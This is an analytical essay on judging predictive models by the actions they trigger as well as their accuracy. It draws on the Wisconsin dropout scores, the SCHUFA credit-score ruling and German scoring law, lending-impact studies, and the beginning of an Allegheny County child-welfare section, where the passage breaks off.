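# Separating prediction from intervention when assessing the risk of AI outputs

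## How a prediction leads to an outcome

Banks, hospitals, courts and schools use statistical models to estimate things about people that nobody yet knows, such as whether a borrower will repay or a pupil will leave school early. Such an estimate is a prediction. A score is a prediction given to a person or another program as a number or rank. An action, or intervention, is what somebody does afterwards, such as refusing the loan or arranging tutoring. The outcome is what eventually happens to the people affected.

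Developers usually judge these models by how well they predict outcomes that are already known from past cases. But a prediction helps or harms people mostly through the action that follows, and even an accurate model can lead to a useless or harmful action. Risk assessors therefore have to decide whether to score the prediction separately from the action. This choice also matters for general-purpose AI, because the effects of a chatbot's answer depend on what the user does with it, and the effects of an AI agent's plan depend on the agent's software tools and permissions.

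### From personal data to outcome

*Bridging Predictions and Interventions* (Raji, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the path from prediction to outcome as a chain. It builds on a longer working paper, *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025), which grew out of a workshop of computer scientists, statisticians, lawyers and social scientists.

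Wisconsin's public schools, for example, use the Dropout Early Warning System, a model that estimates how likely each middle-school pupil is to finish high school on time. The model turns personal data, including attendance, income, gender and race, into a score, and thresholds turn the score into a category. Twice a year, schools receive a list with green, yellow or red beside each name, according to *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (2023), an article by The Markup, an American news organisation that investigates technology. A counsellor or teacher then decides, for example, to give a pupil extra advising hours, and in time the pupil graduates or does not.

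Raji and colleagues add another element, which they call policy change. An organisation that adopts a score also decides who sees it, which cases it covers and what staff may do in response. These decisions, together with the thresholds, displays, users, tools and approval steps, make up the action pipeline, which is everything between a model's output and the outcome.

Whether the predictions are right, what staff do with them, and what those actions achieve are separate questions, and a good answer to one is weak evidence about the others. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo et al., 2025) used nearly a decade of data and found that the Wisconsin system accurately sorts students by their risk of dropping out, but could not rule out that it had no effect on graduation rates. At Georgia State University, a data-driven advising protocol raised graduation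 by 7 percentage points in a six-year randomised trial that Liu and colleagues cite. The comparison is loose (a trial at a university against observational data from a state school system), but the advising itself is at least as likely to explain the difference as more accurate predictions are.

Staff can also keep a prediction from affecting the outcome by not acting on it. Liu and colleagues mention a large pilot in which researchers gave randomly chosen employment caseworkers a tool that recommended the programme with the greatest estimated benefit for each jobseeker. The caseworkers largely ignored the tool.

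### Whether the prediction is right

The two measures that matter most here are AUC and calibration. The AUC (area under the curve, also written AUROC) is the chance that a model ranks a random case with the outcome above a random case without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) discusses a score that officials once considered for allocating donor kidneys. Its AUC was 0.68, so in about 32 percent of comparisons it would predict shorter survival for the patient who in fact lives longer. Calibration is how closely predicted risks match actual frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 20 percent of pupils with a predicted dropout risk of 20 percent will drop out.

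A model can do well on either AUC or calibration while doing badly on the other. If a developer halves every predicted risk, the ranking and the AUC stay the same, but the predictions become badly calibrated. If the model instead predicts the state average for every pupil, calibration is perfect but the AUC is 0.5.

The share of warnings that come true is different from both of these measures. The Markup's *Stitching Your Own Safety Net* (2023) reports that the Wisconsin system is wrong nearly three quarters of the time when it predicts that a student will not graduate on time. This is compatible with the finding that it sorts students accurately. Suppose that 10 pupils in 100 will fail to graduate on time, and that the system flags 16 pupils, 4 of them correctly. Three quarters of the flags are wrong, but they are still informative, because a flagged pupil has a 25 percent risk and an unflagged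 pupil about 7 percent. How much the 12 false alarms matter depends on what the school does in response. An extra talk with a counsellor does a wrongly flagged pupil very little harm, whereas a place in a less demanding class might do a good deal.

A programme with few places has another reason to be wary of the AUC, because it gives every pair of cases equal weight, including pairs ranked too low for outreach workers to reach. *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (2026), which analyses outreach under limited capacity mathematically, finds that choosing a model on such accuracy measures alone is suboptimal.

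Both measures also require comparing predictions with outcomes, which past decisions often hide. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) uses bail as an example. A court learns whether a defendant would return for a hearing only if the judge releases the defendant. Similarly, lenders never learn whether the applicants they refused would have repaid. This gap in outcome data is known as the selective labels problem. Released defendants are not a random sample, so a model's accuracy among them may not carry over to the defendants whom judges kept in jail.

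Past actions can also distort recorded outcomes. If courts introduce services that reduce rearrest, a model trained on data from earlier years will overstate the risk. Liu and colleagues borrow the term "zombie predictions" for this. A risk figure therefore needs a stated default action. Baseline risk is the chance of a bad outcome if staff take that action, which is often to do nothing.

### Who is at risk and who would gain

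Even a perfect estimate of baseline risk does not measure how help would change the outcome. Statisticians define this effect using two potential outcomes for each person, one with help, written Y(1), and one without it, Y(0). The treatment effect is the difference between them. Nobody observes both outcomes for the same person, so researchers estimate average effects instead, for a whole population or for people who share the same recorded characteristics.

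A randomised trial makes such estimates credible because chance decides who gets help. With ordinary records, researchers have to assume that nothing unrecorded influenced both who got help and how they fared. They also need to compare similar people, some of whom got help and some of whom didn't. A score that strictly determines who gets help removes that overlap.

If Y marks a bad outcome, an organisation with limited places can offer them to people at highest baseline risk, those for whom E[Y(0) | X], the expected outcome without help given their characteristics X, exceeds some threshold. It can instead offer them to the people expected to gain most from help, those for whom E[Y(0) − Y(1) | X] exceeds some threshold.

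Suppose a program has 100 places, and its help lowers the risk of a bad outcome from 40 to 38 percent in group A and from 20 to 10 percent in group B. The highest-risk rule gives every place to group A and prevents 2 bad outcomes, while the greatest-gain rule gives every place to group B and prevents 10. If the groups are the same size, a lottery would prevent 6 on average, so targeting by risk does worse here than choosing at random. Better prediction would not change this, because the risk estimates in the example are already exactly right.

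Evidence on how often real programmes look like this is mixed. A 2003 study that Liu and colleagues discuss examined an American scheme that steered unemployed people at high risk of a long spell on benefits towards compulsory training. It found that the predicted length of the spell was generally unrelated to the effect of the training. In Swiss data, by contrast, Zezulka and Genin report in *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes* (2025) that training tended to work better for higher-risk workers, whom caseworkers had been less likely to assign to the most effective programmes. They recommend predicting the outcome under each available action. In the example above, officials would then see "40 or 38" and "20 or 10" instead of "40" and "20", and could debate priorities using the same figures.

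Those figures are hard to get. In *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources*, Sharma and Wilder (2024) tested targeting by risk and targeting by gain on data from five randomised trials: grants to very poor families in India, job training in the United States, liquorice for sore throats after surgery, acupuncture for chronic headache, and small classes in Tennessee. People at higher baseline risk gained somewhat more in most of the trials, though with wide margins of error, and in the job-training data gain did not vary with risk. With the information a real programme would have, targeting by gain clearly beat targeting by risk only in the Tennessee data. When Sharma and Wilder gave the model part of the outcome data in advance, targeting by gain won in all five. No programme could have that data, and a ranking that uses it is almost bound to win,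 so I would treat the result as an upper limit on the advantage of targeting by gain.

There are also moral reasons to help the people at highest risk. Many people think help should go to those in greatest need, even if it achieves less. Sharma and Wilder found that, where targeting by gain worked at all, targeting by risk was usually better only if a policymaker weighted the welfare of someone at the 75th percentile of risk more than about 4.5 times as heavily as that of someone at the 25th. In the two-group example, the break-even weight is 5. Some people would accept such a weight, but an agency that simply ranks by risk adopts it without discussion.

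### When prediction alone is enough

For some decisions nobody needs to estimate a treatment effect. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015), in *Prediction Policy Problems*, contrast a policymaker in a drought, who wonders whether to pay for a rain dance, with one who sees clouds and wonders whether to take an umbrella to work. They write the payoff as π, the decision as X₀ and the uncertain event, rain, as Y. A change in the decision then affects the payoff along two routes:

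$$\frac{d\pi}{dX_0}=\frac{\partial \pi}{\partial X_0}(Y)+\frac{\partial \pi}{\partial Y}\,\frac{\partial Y}{\partial X_0}$$

The payoff from an action has two parts. The first is the action's direct value, which depends on whether it rains, so estimating it takes a prediction. The second is the value that comes from changing whether it rains, and estimating that takes causal inference. An umbrella has only direct value because it does not affect the weather. A rain dance has no direct value, so any value it has must come from changing the rain. Prediction is enough when the action does not affect the predicted event and people already know what the action is worth if the event occurs.

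Kleinberg and colleagues' real example is hip and knee replacement for patients on Medicare, the American public insurance scheme for older people. Recovery takes months, so the operation is futile for a patient who soon dies of something else. They used insurance claims to predict death between 1 and 12 months after surgery, then simulated replacing the riskiest tenth of patients with eligible people at lower risk. This would avert 10,512 futile operations and redirect $158 million a year. It would also postpone surgery for 38,533 people who would not have died.

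Wang and colleagues object that almost four patients would lose an operation for each futile operation averted, and that the model treats everyone at a given risk of death as gaining equally from surgery. Kleinberg and colleagues had partly anticipated this by checking signs of likely benefit, such as the number of visits to a doctor for joint pain, which did not vary significantly with predicted mortality. That is reassuring about the average patient, but such signs only roughly indicate how much an operation would help a particular patient.

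*On the Actionability of Outcome Prediction* (Liu, Barocas, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2024) narrows the umbrella category considerably. It proves, within a simple model, that predicting the outcome is never the best guide to action unless a single decisive action exists. In its example, a college can offer tutoring or financial aid. Suppose a student stays only if they have enough free time and know enough mathematics, and lacks each with a probability of one quarter, independently. Seven students in sixteen will then leave. Of those seven, three lack only time, three lack only mathematics and one lacks both. If an official knows for certain which students will leave and offers them tutoring, it works for three in seven. If tutoring costs half of what keeping a student is worth, the offer costs more than it gains. A test that identifies students who have the time but lack the mathematics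 is a worse predictor of who leaves, but tutoring works for every student it identifies.

Barabas, Virza and colleagues (2018), in *Interventions over Predictions*, argue that the debate over risk scores in criminal justice has focused on bias and accuracy when it should focus on what the scores are for. They say that forecasting crime reveals little about its causes, and that the justice system's effects on people help keep the cycle of crime going. They would use machine learning to find variables for a causal model, with the aim of reducing risk.

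Wang and colleagues extend the criticism to any system that uses machine learning to predict a person's future and bases a decision on the prediction. They call this predictive optimisation, presume it is illegitimate, and want developers to have to show that a tool is not harmful. The most relevant of their seven objections here is that good predictions may not lead to good decisions. If a student is likely to drop out because the family is moving to another city, tutoring will not help. Setting a higher bail because of a high risk score can itself make reoffending more likely. A court that focuses on predicting who will miss a hearing may overlook reminders, which reduce missed hearings.

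This seems right as a warning about what accuracy can establish. Wang and colleagues also say that they found no problem in which causal modelling was unnecessary, but that claim is harder to generalise because they drew on 47 examples and closely studied eight, chosen for how severe and widespread their effects were. The two lead authors, Angelina Wang and Sayash Kapoor, later signed the 2026 paper by Raji and colleagues, which accepts that pure prediction is sufficient in many cases. Supporters of prediction have also moderated their position. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues estimate that algorithmic predictions could reduce crime by people on bail, but they say this value depends on being clear about how predictions lead to decisions.

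### Adding up the harm

The links of the chain combine into one expression. Write *o* for an output of the model and *a* for an action:

$$\text{expected harm}=\sum_{o}\sum_{a}P(o)\;P(a\mid o,\text{pipeline})\;E[\text{harm}\mid o,a]$$

For each pair of output and action, an assessor multiplies the probability of the output by the probability that somebody takes the action, given that output and the pipeline, and by the expected harm given that output and action. The sum of these products over all pairs is the expected harm of the system in use.

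In a hypothetical school system with 1,000 pupils, a model marks 200 red and 800 green. Without intervention, 30 percent of the red pupils and 5 percent of the green ones drop out. Tutoring lowers a red pupil's risk to 24 percent, while transferring the pupil to a less demanding track instead raises it to 36 percent.

| What staff do with the red list | Dropouts per 1,000 pupils |
|---|---|
| Ignore it | 100 |
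| Tutor half of the red pupils | 94 |
| Tutor all of the red pupils | 88 |
| Transfer all of the red pupils | 112 |

The model, its AUC and its calibration against the no-help default are the same in every row, so the assessor needs the second and third factors to know whether the system reduces or increases harm. The third factor, the harm that would follow if staff took the action, is also easy to get wrong. School records may not reveal it, since counsellors might offer tutoring mainly to the pupils who seem most willing.

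The output appears in that third factor alongside the action because a score can hurt somebody even if nobody acts on it. In The Markup's *We're Not Living a Predicted Life* (2023), a Wisconsin student objected to algorithms that label children "high risk" or "make people feel less than". *Beyond "Fairness"* (2021), a paper on AI in education, similarly argues that dropout prediction perpetuates the stigma of the "dropout" however accurate it is. This evidence is testimony and argument, and neither source measures the size of the harm. It is still in tension with the position of Raji and colleagues that these systems can affect outcomes only by influencing decisions. Their position is sound for a score that only a counsellor sees, provided that "decision" includes a teacher quietly expecting less of a pupil, but it no longer holds once pupils learn their own colour.

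Scoring prediction and action separately can mean two things. Some people would score only the prediction and use that score as the risk of the whole system, which gives all four rows of the table the same score. Others would score each link with its own evidence: past records for the accuracy of the prediction, observation or experiments for the response of staff, and trials for the effect of the action. Raji and colleagues favour scoring each link because it shows what to fix. The organisation needs to change the display or the workflow if staff ignore an accurate prediction, and it needs a better intervention if they follow the prediction and nothing improves.

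Evidence for the different links between a prediction and an outcome rarely comes from the same source. Raji and colleagues note that New York City publishes extensive material on how well its pretrial risk tool predicts, but not on how judges' release decisions change with the score. Separate studies estimate how detention affects defendants, but include no information about the tool.

Improving one link can also change the others. Staff learn to disregard a model that raises too many alarms, so changing the model changes how likely they are to act. *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness* (2026) builds this into a method for estimating a new model's effect from trials of older ones. The method assumes that users learn which groups of people a model performs well for. How staff responded to last year's model is therefore only a provisional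 guide to how they will respond to its replacement, even if the replacement is more accurate.

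## Credit scoring: when a score counts as a decision

Many banks buy credit scores from agencies that collect data about people's debts and payments. The agency makes the prediction and the bank acts on it, so each can hold the other responsible when a refused borrower asks why. In Europe, it matters which of them made the "decision", because the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, restricts fully automated decisions. The leading case on credit scores is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), from the EU's highest court, the CJEU. Lawyers usually call it SCHUFA, after the German credit agency involved.

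### The refused loan

In July 2018 a German woman, called OQ in court papers, applied to TeamBank for a 5,000-euro loan. SCHUFA sent the bank a score of 85.96 percent. TeamBank classed the score as "significantly increased to high risk" and turned her down, although SCHUFA had no record of missed payments, according to PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*.

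SCHUFA is a private company that holds data on more than 68 million people in Germany (Huertas, 2026, *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms*). It places each person in a group with similar characteristics and predicts that the person will behave as that group has. OQ asked what data SCHUFA held about her and demanded that it erase entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions about contracts. Hesse's data protection authority sided with SCHUFA. OQ appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which referred the question to the CJEU.

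Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The CJEU reads this as a prohibition that applies even if nobody complains. The prohibition does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Someone subject to such a decision can also demand "meaningful information about the logic involved".

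The Court rejected SCHUFA's defence that its score only prepared the way for a decision by the bank. The GDPR does not define "decision", and the Court held that the concept is broad enough to include the calculation of a score. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA calculated its scores automatically. The decision must also have a significant effect, and for this the Court relied on the Wiesbaden court's factual finding that an insufficient score leads a bank to refuse a consumer's loan application "in almost all cases". The Court concluded that an agency makes an automated decision by producing a score if a third party "draws strongly" on that score when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract.

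Under this reasoning, the human involvement that matters for the credit agency is in producing the score. Noguera (2024), in *Case C-634/21, OQ v. Land Hessen (C.J.E.U.)*, writes that a bank employee made the final decision on OQ's loan, and that companies had generally assumed such a person kept them outside Article 22. If the score is itself the decision, the agency can't rely on an employee who acts after the score is produced, and nobody at SCHUFA weighed up OQ's case.

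The Court also reasoned that if only the bank's refusal were a decision, the borrower would be left without an explanation of her score. OQ could not demand the logic of the score from SCHUFA, because SCHUFA would have decided nothing. She could perhaps demand it from the bank, but a bank generally does not know how SCHUFA calculates its scores.

### How strongly must a bank rely on a score?

Under this test, the agency's legal position oddly depends on how its customers use the score. Nathan Genicot, in *To Score Is to Decide* (Verfassungsblog, 2023), points out that the same score could count as a decision when one bank uses it as its only criterion, but not when another bank treats it as one factor among several. The agency must also tell people about automated decisions before it processes their data, even though it may not know who will buy the score or for what, since employers and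 insurers use credit scores too.

The Court's rule takes account of how likely a low score is to lead to a refusal. That likelihood depends on the bank's thresholds and staff, so applying the rule requires examining the bank's practices as well as the score. Whether this is fair to the agency depends on how much it knows about those practices, and in OQ's case it knew a lot. PPC Land reports that SCHUFA had built a scorecard exclusively for this TeamBank product, using the bank's own history of defaults. An agency that tailors a score to one lender's loans can find out how the lender uses it. The objection that the rule is unfair has more force when an agency sells a general-purpose score to thousands of customers.

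In *Key takeaways from the CJEU's recent automated decision-making rulings*, Boardman and Lölfing question the factual finding about "almost all cases" because, in their experience as data protection lawyers, agencies typically tell lenders in their contracts not to base a decision on the score alone. But a contract is poor evidence of what loan officers do. TeamBank told the Hessian authority that it requests the SCHUFA score for every application and uses it at several stages of its assessment, while maintaining that the score was one factor among many. When the case returned to Wiesbaden, the court held that this was enough reliance for Article 22 to apply.

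The refusal rate is not ideal evidence either. Suppose a bank refuses 97 of every 100 applicants with low scores. If its staff would have refused 90 of them anyway because of their income and existing debts, the score changed about 7 decisions. If they would have refused only 40, it changed about 57. The refusal rate is 97 percent in both cases, but the bank draws strongly on the score, in any sense that matters to applicants, only in the second. To tell the two cases apart, someone has to estimate the score's effect on the bank's decisions. A bank could withhold the score from its staff for a random sample of applications, or a regulator could compare applicants just above and just below a cut-off. The CJEU did not require such an estimate, and it did not specify how much influence a score must have for a bank to draw "strongly" on it.

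The argument about a gap in protection does not depend on this estimate. A borrower whose score made the difference in a close case has as much reason to want an explanation as one whose score determined the outcome by itself, and the bank is just as unable to give it. If the gap is the real problem, agencies should have to explain every score they sell for use in decisions about individuals, which is a broader duty than the one the Court imposed. Genicot similarly suggests treating all credit agency scores as decisions. However, Article 22 would then forbid even a score that its buyer ignores, unless an exception applied.

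### What the agency must now explain

In February 2025, the CJEU ruled on what the explanation must contain, in *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing about 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by the agency Dun & Bradstreet rated the customer's finances as too weak. The Court held that the agency must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to that person's data. Telling the person how far different data would have changed the result might be enough, but handing over a complicated formula is not, because most people could not understand it. If the agency believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must show the disputed material to the authority or court, which weighs the two sides' interests.

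The Wiesbaden court applied this to OQ's case on 19 November 2025. PPC Land reports that SCHUFA must name the data it used, rank the factors by influence, say how changing them would alter the result, and explain why 85.96 percent counted as a high risk. SCHUFA may keep the formula and the make-up of its comparison groups secret.

Such an explanation covers OQ's score but not TeamBank's decision. She could learn from it that closing an account would have raised her score by two points, but she would also need TeamBank's cut-off and its view of her income to know whether two points would have got her the loan. She also couldn't learn from it whether closing the account would make her more likely to repay. The score may fall as the number of accounts rises only because people in financial trouble tend to open more of them.

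German courts may still narrow the duty. At a hearing on 18 June 2026, the Federal Court of Justice took the preliminary view that people have a comprehensive right to information only where there is automated decision-making, and that calculating a score does not necessarily qualify (Ad Hoc News, 2026). The court set its ruling for 21 October 2026. The preliminary view fits the wording of the CJEU's test, which requires someone to establish how the buyer used the score.

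### Germany writes rules for the score itself

The SCHUFA judgment also made the legality of the agency's business uncertain. Section 31 of Germany's data protection act regulated the use of scores but not their creation, and the CJEU left the Wiesbaden court to verify whether such a provision could authorise what SCHUFA did. If it could not, SCHUFA had been breaking the law by producing scores at all. The Bundestag responded by attaching a new section 37a to a consumer credit law it passed in April 2026, according to *Bundestag stärkt Rechte von Verbraucher:innen bei der Kreditvergabe* (2026), a statement by iff, a German research institute for financial services. The law is due to take effect on 20 November 2026.

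The text in the official gazette, Bundesgesetzblatt (2026), applies to anyone who "creates or uses" a probability about a person's future behaviour to decide on a contract with them. It lifts the Article 22 prohibition if several conditions are met. The score may not use age, sex, name, home address, social media, bank account transactions or sensitive data such as health and ethnicity. The data must be demonstrably relevant to the prediction under a scientifically recognised statistical method. On request, the scorer must disclose the data and criteria it used, the weights of the most influential criteria, how informative the particular score is, and who received it.

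Separate provisions cover the action. People can contest a decision based on a score, state their view and have a human decide. A consumer lender that checks creditworthiness automatically must explain, on request, how the automated processing affected its decision, and must review that decision. If it refuses the loan, it must tell the applicant that it used automated processing and how to challenge the refusal. The statute therefore requires both companies to explain the parts they control.

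As written, this also meets Genicot's objection, because the conditions on a score depend on the agency's purpose in creating it, not on how much weight a particular bank gives it. But the same problem may arise under EU law. Germany's power to write such rules comes from the exception in Article 22 for decisions that national law authorises. In its reference to the CJEU, the Wiesbaden court observed that the GDPR seems to leave Germany no power to add conditions if scoring falls outside Article 22. An agency could therefore argue that section 37a does not bind it when its customers give a score little weight.

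Article 22 has been under revision since November 2025, when the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in its Digital Omnibus package. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal would move the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. According to *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (Barczentewicz, 2026), member state governments kept the prohibition by restoring the phrase "right not to be subject" in their compromise text of May 2026. That text would also have the EU's board of national privacy regulators specify the criteria for decisions based on profiling. Governments were still commenting on 19 June, as the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital rules)* (2026) shows, so Germany drafted section 37a to fit the existing article.

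On 17 March 2026, SCHUFA introduced a simpler scoring method that uses twelve published criteria, each worth a stated number of points, instead of more than 250 possible factors. Consumers can add up their own score, but they still cannot calculate what a given bank will do with it.

### The AI Act and American credit law

Under the EU's AI Act, whether a credit-scoring system is high-risk does not depend on how strongly a bank relies on the score. The Act lists systems intended to evaluate people's creditworthiness or establish their credit score as high-risk, with an exception for detecting fraud. Article 6(3) exempts listed systems that pose no significant risk of harm, including those that do not materially influence the outcome of a decision. One of its examples is a system that performs a preparatory task, which is roughly how SCHUFA had described its scoring. But the exemption does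 not apply to listed systems that profile people. The GDPR defines profiling as evaluating aspects of a person by automated processing of their data, and it is hard to see how anyone could score an individual's credit automatically without profiling them.

A credit-scoring AI system is therefore high-risk even if no bank that buys it uses the score. This makes the rule predictable for the developer, who knows the intended purpose before the first sale, but the classification reveals little about how much harm a particular deployment does. The Act partly compensates by making developers responsible for matters such as data quality, accuracy and documentation, and requiring lenders to organise human oversight. The Act has its own gap, since it covers only AI systems and lawyers can dispute whether a published table of twelve criteria is one. Article 22 applies to automated processing of any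 kind.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to apply in August 2026, but an amendment moved them to 2 December 2027. The Council adopted the amendment on 29 June 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*, 2026).

American law separates the agency's duties from the lender's more sharply than EU law does. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, an agency must follow reasonable procedures to assure the "maximum possible accuracy" of the information in a credit report. This duty covers facts, such as whether a debt belongs to the person named, so an agency can meet it and still sell a score that predicts repayment badly. A lender that refuses credit because of a report must name the agency, disclose any score it used, and state that the agency did not make the decision and cannot explain it. SCHUFA also argued that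 the lender, not the agency, made the decision, but the EU Court of Justice rejected that argument.

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing Regulation B require a lender to give the specific principal reasons for refusing credit. Under Regulation B, the lender cannot give as its reason that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. A lender that buys scores therefore needs to know what lowered them, and American scoring companies supply short reason codes with each score. The agency also has a disclosure duty. According to Verfassungsblog, consumers can buy their score from it, along with the key factors that lowered it, however the score is later used.

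The gap that worried the CJEU arises when the law requires the lender to explain its decision but does not ensure that the lender gets the necessary information, so a law can treat the bank as the only decision-maker and still avoid the gap. A weakness of the American rules is that a reason code such as "too many recent applications for credit" may be accurate without telling the applicant how much it mattered. The rules also contain no general ban on fully automated refusals. They leave more room for prediction than section 37a does, because Regulation B lets a lender use age in a statistically sound scoring system, provided that being elderly does not count against the applicant.

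### What a loan does to the borrower

All these rules are mainly about refusals. A granted loan can also do harm, and an accurate score does not prevent it. Lydia Liu, Sarah Dean and colleagues (2018) modelled this in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*. In their simulations, a borrower who repays gains 75 points on their credit score, one who defaults loses 150, and a refused applicant's score stays the same. If *p* is the probability of repayment, the expected change from receiving a loan is

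$$\Delta(p)=75p-150(1-p)=225p-150$$

This is negative whenever *p* is below two thirds. The lender also has a break-even point, which may differ from this one. If it gains *g* on a repaid loan and loses *ℓ* on a default, it expects a profit when *p* exceeds *ℓ*/(*g* + *ℓ*). The table compares two hypothetical lenders that each gain 100 euros on every repaid loan.

| Chance of repayment | Expected change in borrower's score | Expected profit if a default costs €100 | Expected profit if a default costs €400 |
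|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −37.5 | €0 | −€150 |
| 60% | −15 | €20 | −€100 |
| 66.7% | 0 | €33 | −€67 |
| 80% | +30 | €60 | €0 |
| 90% | +52.5 | €80 | €50 |

The first lender expects to profit from anyone with more than a 50 percent chance of repaying. Suppose it lends to 100 people who each have a 60 percent chance. Sixty repay and gain a total of 4,500 points, while forty default and lose 6,000. The lender earns 2,000 euros, and the average borrower ends up 15 points worse off. The predictions are perfectly calibrated, so a calibration test would not reveal a problem. If a model could identify the sixty who will repay, the lender could refuse the other forty, and both sides would gain. The conflict comes from the model's remaining uncertainty about who will repay, which is large in consumer lending.

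Liu, Dean and colleagues assumed that lenders, unlike this one, are stricter than borrowers' interests require, so every profitable loan also raises the borrower's expected score. Using about 300,000 American credit scores from 2003, they simulated lenders for whom a default costs four or ten times what a repaid loan earns, which gives break-even repayment probabilities of 80 and about 91 percent. Lenders that maximised profit did not lower average scores. When a fairness rule required the four-to-one lender to approve equal shares of Black and white applicants, it lent to so many Black applicants that their average score fell. The same rule did not lower their average score with the ten-to-one lender.

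Their assumption is reasonable for a bank that charges moderate interest on unsecured loans, since one default cancels the earnings from many customers who repay. It fails for a lender with high interest rates or good collateral. Ignoring other costs, a lender that charges 50 percent interest and recovers half the principal from defaulters gains as much from each repaid loan as it loses on each default, so it breaks even when half its borrowers repay. The people most exposed to loans that profit the lender but harm the borrower are therefore likely to be customers of expensive lenders.

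Strict lenders cause the opposite problem by refusing people whose scores a loan would, on average, raise. If we read OQ's 85.96 percent as her chance of repaying, the model predicts that a loan would have raised her score by about 43 points on average. With that chance of repaying, the ten-to-one lender would still have refused her, though the four-to-one lender would have accepted her.

A credit score is also a crude measure of someone's welfare. In *Expanding Credit Access* (2010), Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman persuaded a South African lender to reconsider a random selection of applicants whom it had narrowly rejected. Over the following months, these applicants did better than the others on a wide range of measures, including employment and food consumption, even though the loans cost about 200 percent a year. The loans also seem to have been profitable. By contrast, in *Do Payday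 Loans Cause Bankruptcy?* (2019), Paige Skiba and Jeremy Tobacman compared people just above and just below an American payday lender's credit-score cut-off. They found that approval of a first application raised the rate of one type of bankruptcy by about 2.5 percentage points over two years, although the typical loan was only 300 dollars. Their comparison was not randomised, but applicants just either side of a cut-off should be much alike. The two studies differ too much in their loans, borrowers and outcomes to settle what expensive credit does in general, so a lender would have to measure the effect of its own loans.

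### Whether the terms of a loan change the risk

Randomised experiments show that a borrower's chance of repayment depends partly on the loan, whereas the delayed-impact model treats it as fixed for each borrower. *Observing Unobservables* (Karlan and Zinman, 2009) reports an experiment in which a South African lender mailed 58,000 loan offers to former customers at randomly chosen interest rates. The lender then gave some of those who accepted a lower rate than the letter had offered. They had agreed to the same offer as borrowers who paid the full rate, so any difference in repayment had to come from the rate they paid, not from the kind of person the offer attracted. The lender also promised a randomly chosen group cheaper loans in future if they kept up their payments.

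Karlan and Zinman found strong evidence that such incentives affect repayment, most clearly the promise of cheaper future loans. They estimated that roughly 13 to 21 percent of defaults were due to moral hazard, meaning that the borrowers would have repaid under terms that gave them more reason or ability to do so. Since most defaults were not of this kind, a score that ignores the terms can still rank borrowers usefully. But the share is large enough to matter to a lender that charges its riskiest customers the highest rates, because those rates may help cause the defaults the score predicted.

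It is not obvious which loan terms help borrowers. *Targeted Debt Relief and the Origins of Financial Distress* (Dobbie and Song, 2020) studied an experiment that offered struggling American credit-card borrowers a mix of lower monthly payments and reduced interest. The reduced interest improved their finances even though it took effect only after three to five years. The lower payments gave relief at once but had no positive effect, so a lender that assumed people default because they are short of cash this month would have chosen the wrong remedy.

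A change in loan terms can raise defaults and still leave borrowers better off. In *Does the Classic Microfinance Model Discourage Entrepreneurship Among the Poor?* (2013), Erica Field, Rohini Pande and colleagues randomly gave some microfinance clients in India a two-month grace period before their first repayment. These clients invested more in their businesses and earned higher long-run profits, but they also defaulted more often. A lender who judged the grace period by a score built to predict default would consider it a failure.

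A credit score is thus a prediction about a person with a particular type of loan. For example, SCHUFA based TeamBank's scorecard on defaults among that bank's own borrowers, and it gave harsher predictions than SCHUFA's standard score for banks. Nobody can tell from the resulting 85.96 percent how OQ would have managed with a smaller loan, a lower rate or a longer term. To find out, a lender would need a prediction for each set of terms, much as Zezulka and Genin recommend for training programmes. The lender's ordinary records are a poor basis for such predictions, because of the selective labels problem and because riskier borrowers usually got worse terms. Varying the terms at random for some customers, as the South African lender did, would separate the effect of the terms from the effect of the borrower's risk.

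## Allegheny County: a child-welfare score that predicts the agency's own action

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in August 2016 to help child-welfare staff decide which reports of suspected maltreatment to investigate. The tool's score predicts whether the authorities will take a child away from home, unlike a credit score, which predicts something the borrower does.

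### From the hotline call to an investigation

Pennsylvania law requires counties to investigate every report that alleges child abuse as the state defines it. The county can choose whether to investigate other reports, which mostly concern neglect, and the tool informs only this choice. These other reports made up 11,751 of the 15,768 the county received in 2017, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019).

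A call screener writes down the allegation, lists the people in the household and looks them up in the county's data warehouse. The screener then runs the tool, which draws on records of earlier child-welfare cases, jail, juvenile probation, mental health and addiction services, and births. Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues (2019) developed the second version for the county and describe it in *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*. This version gives each child a score from 1 to 20. Each step covers five percent of past cases, so a child who scores 20 is in the top five percent for predicted risk. The screener sees only the highest score in the household.

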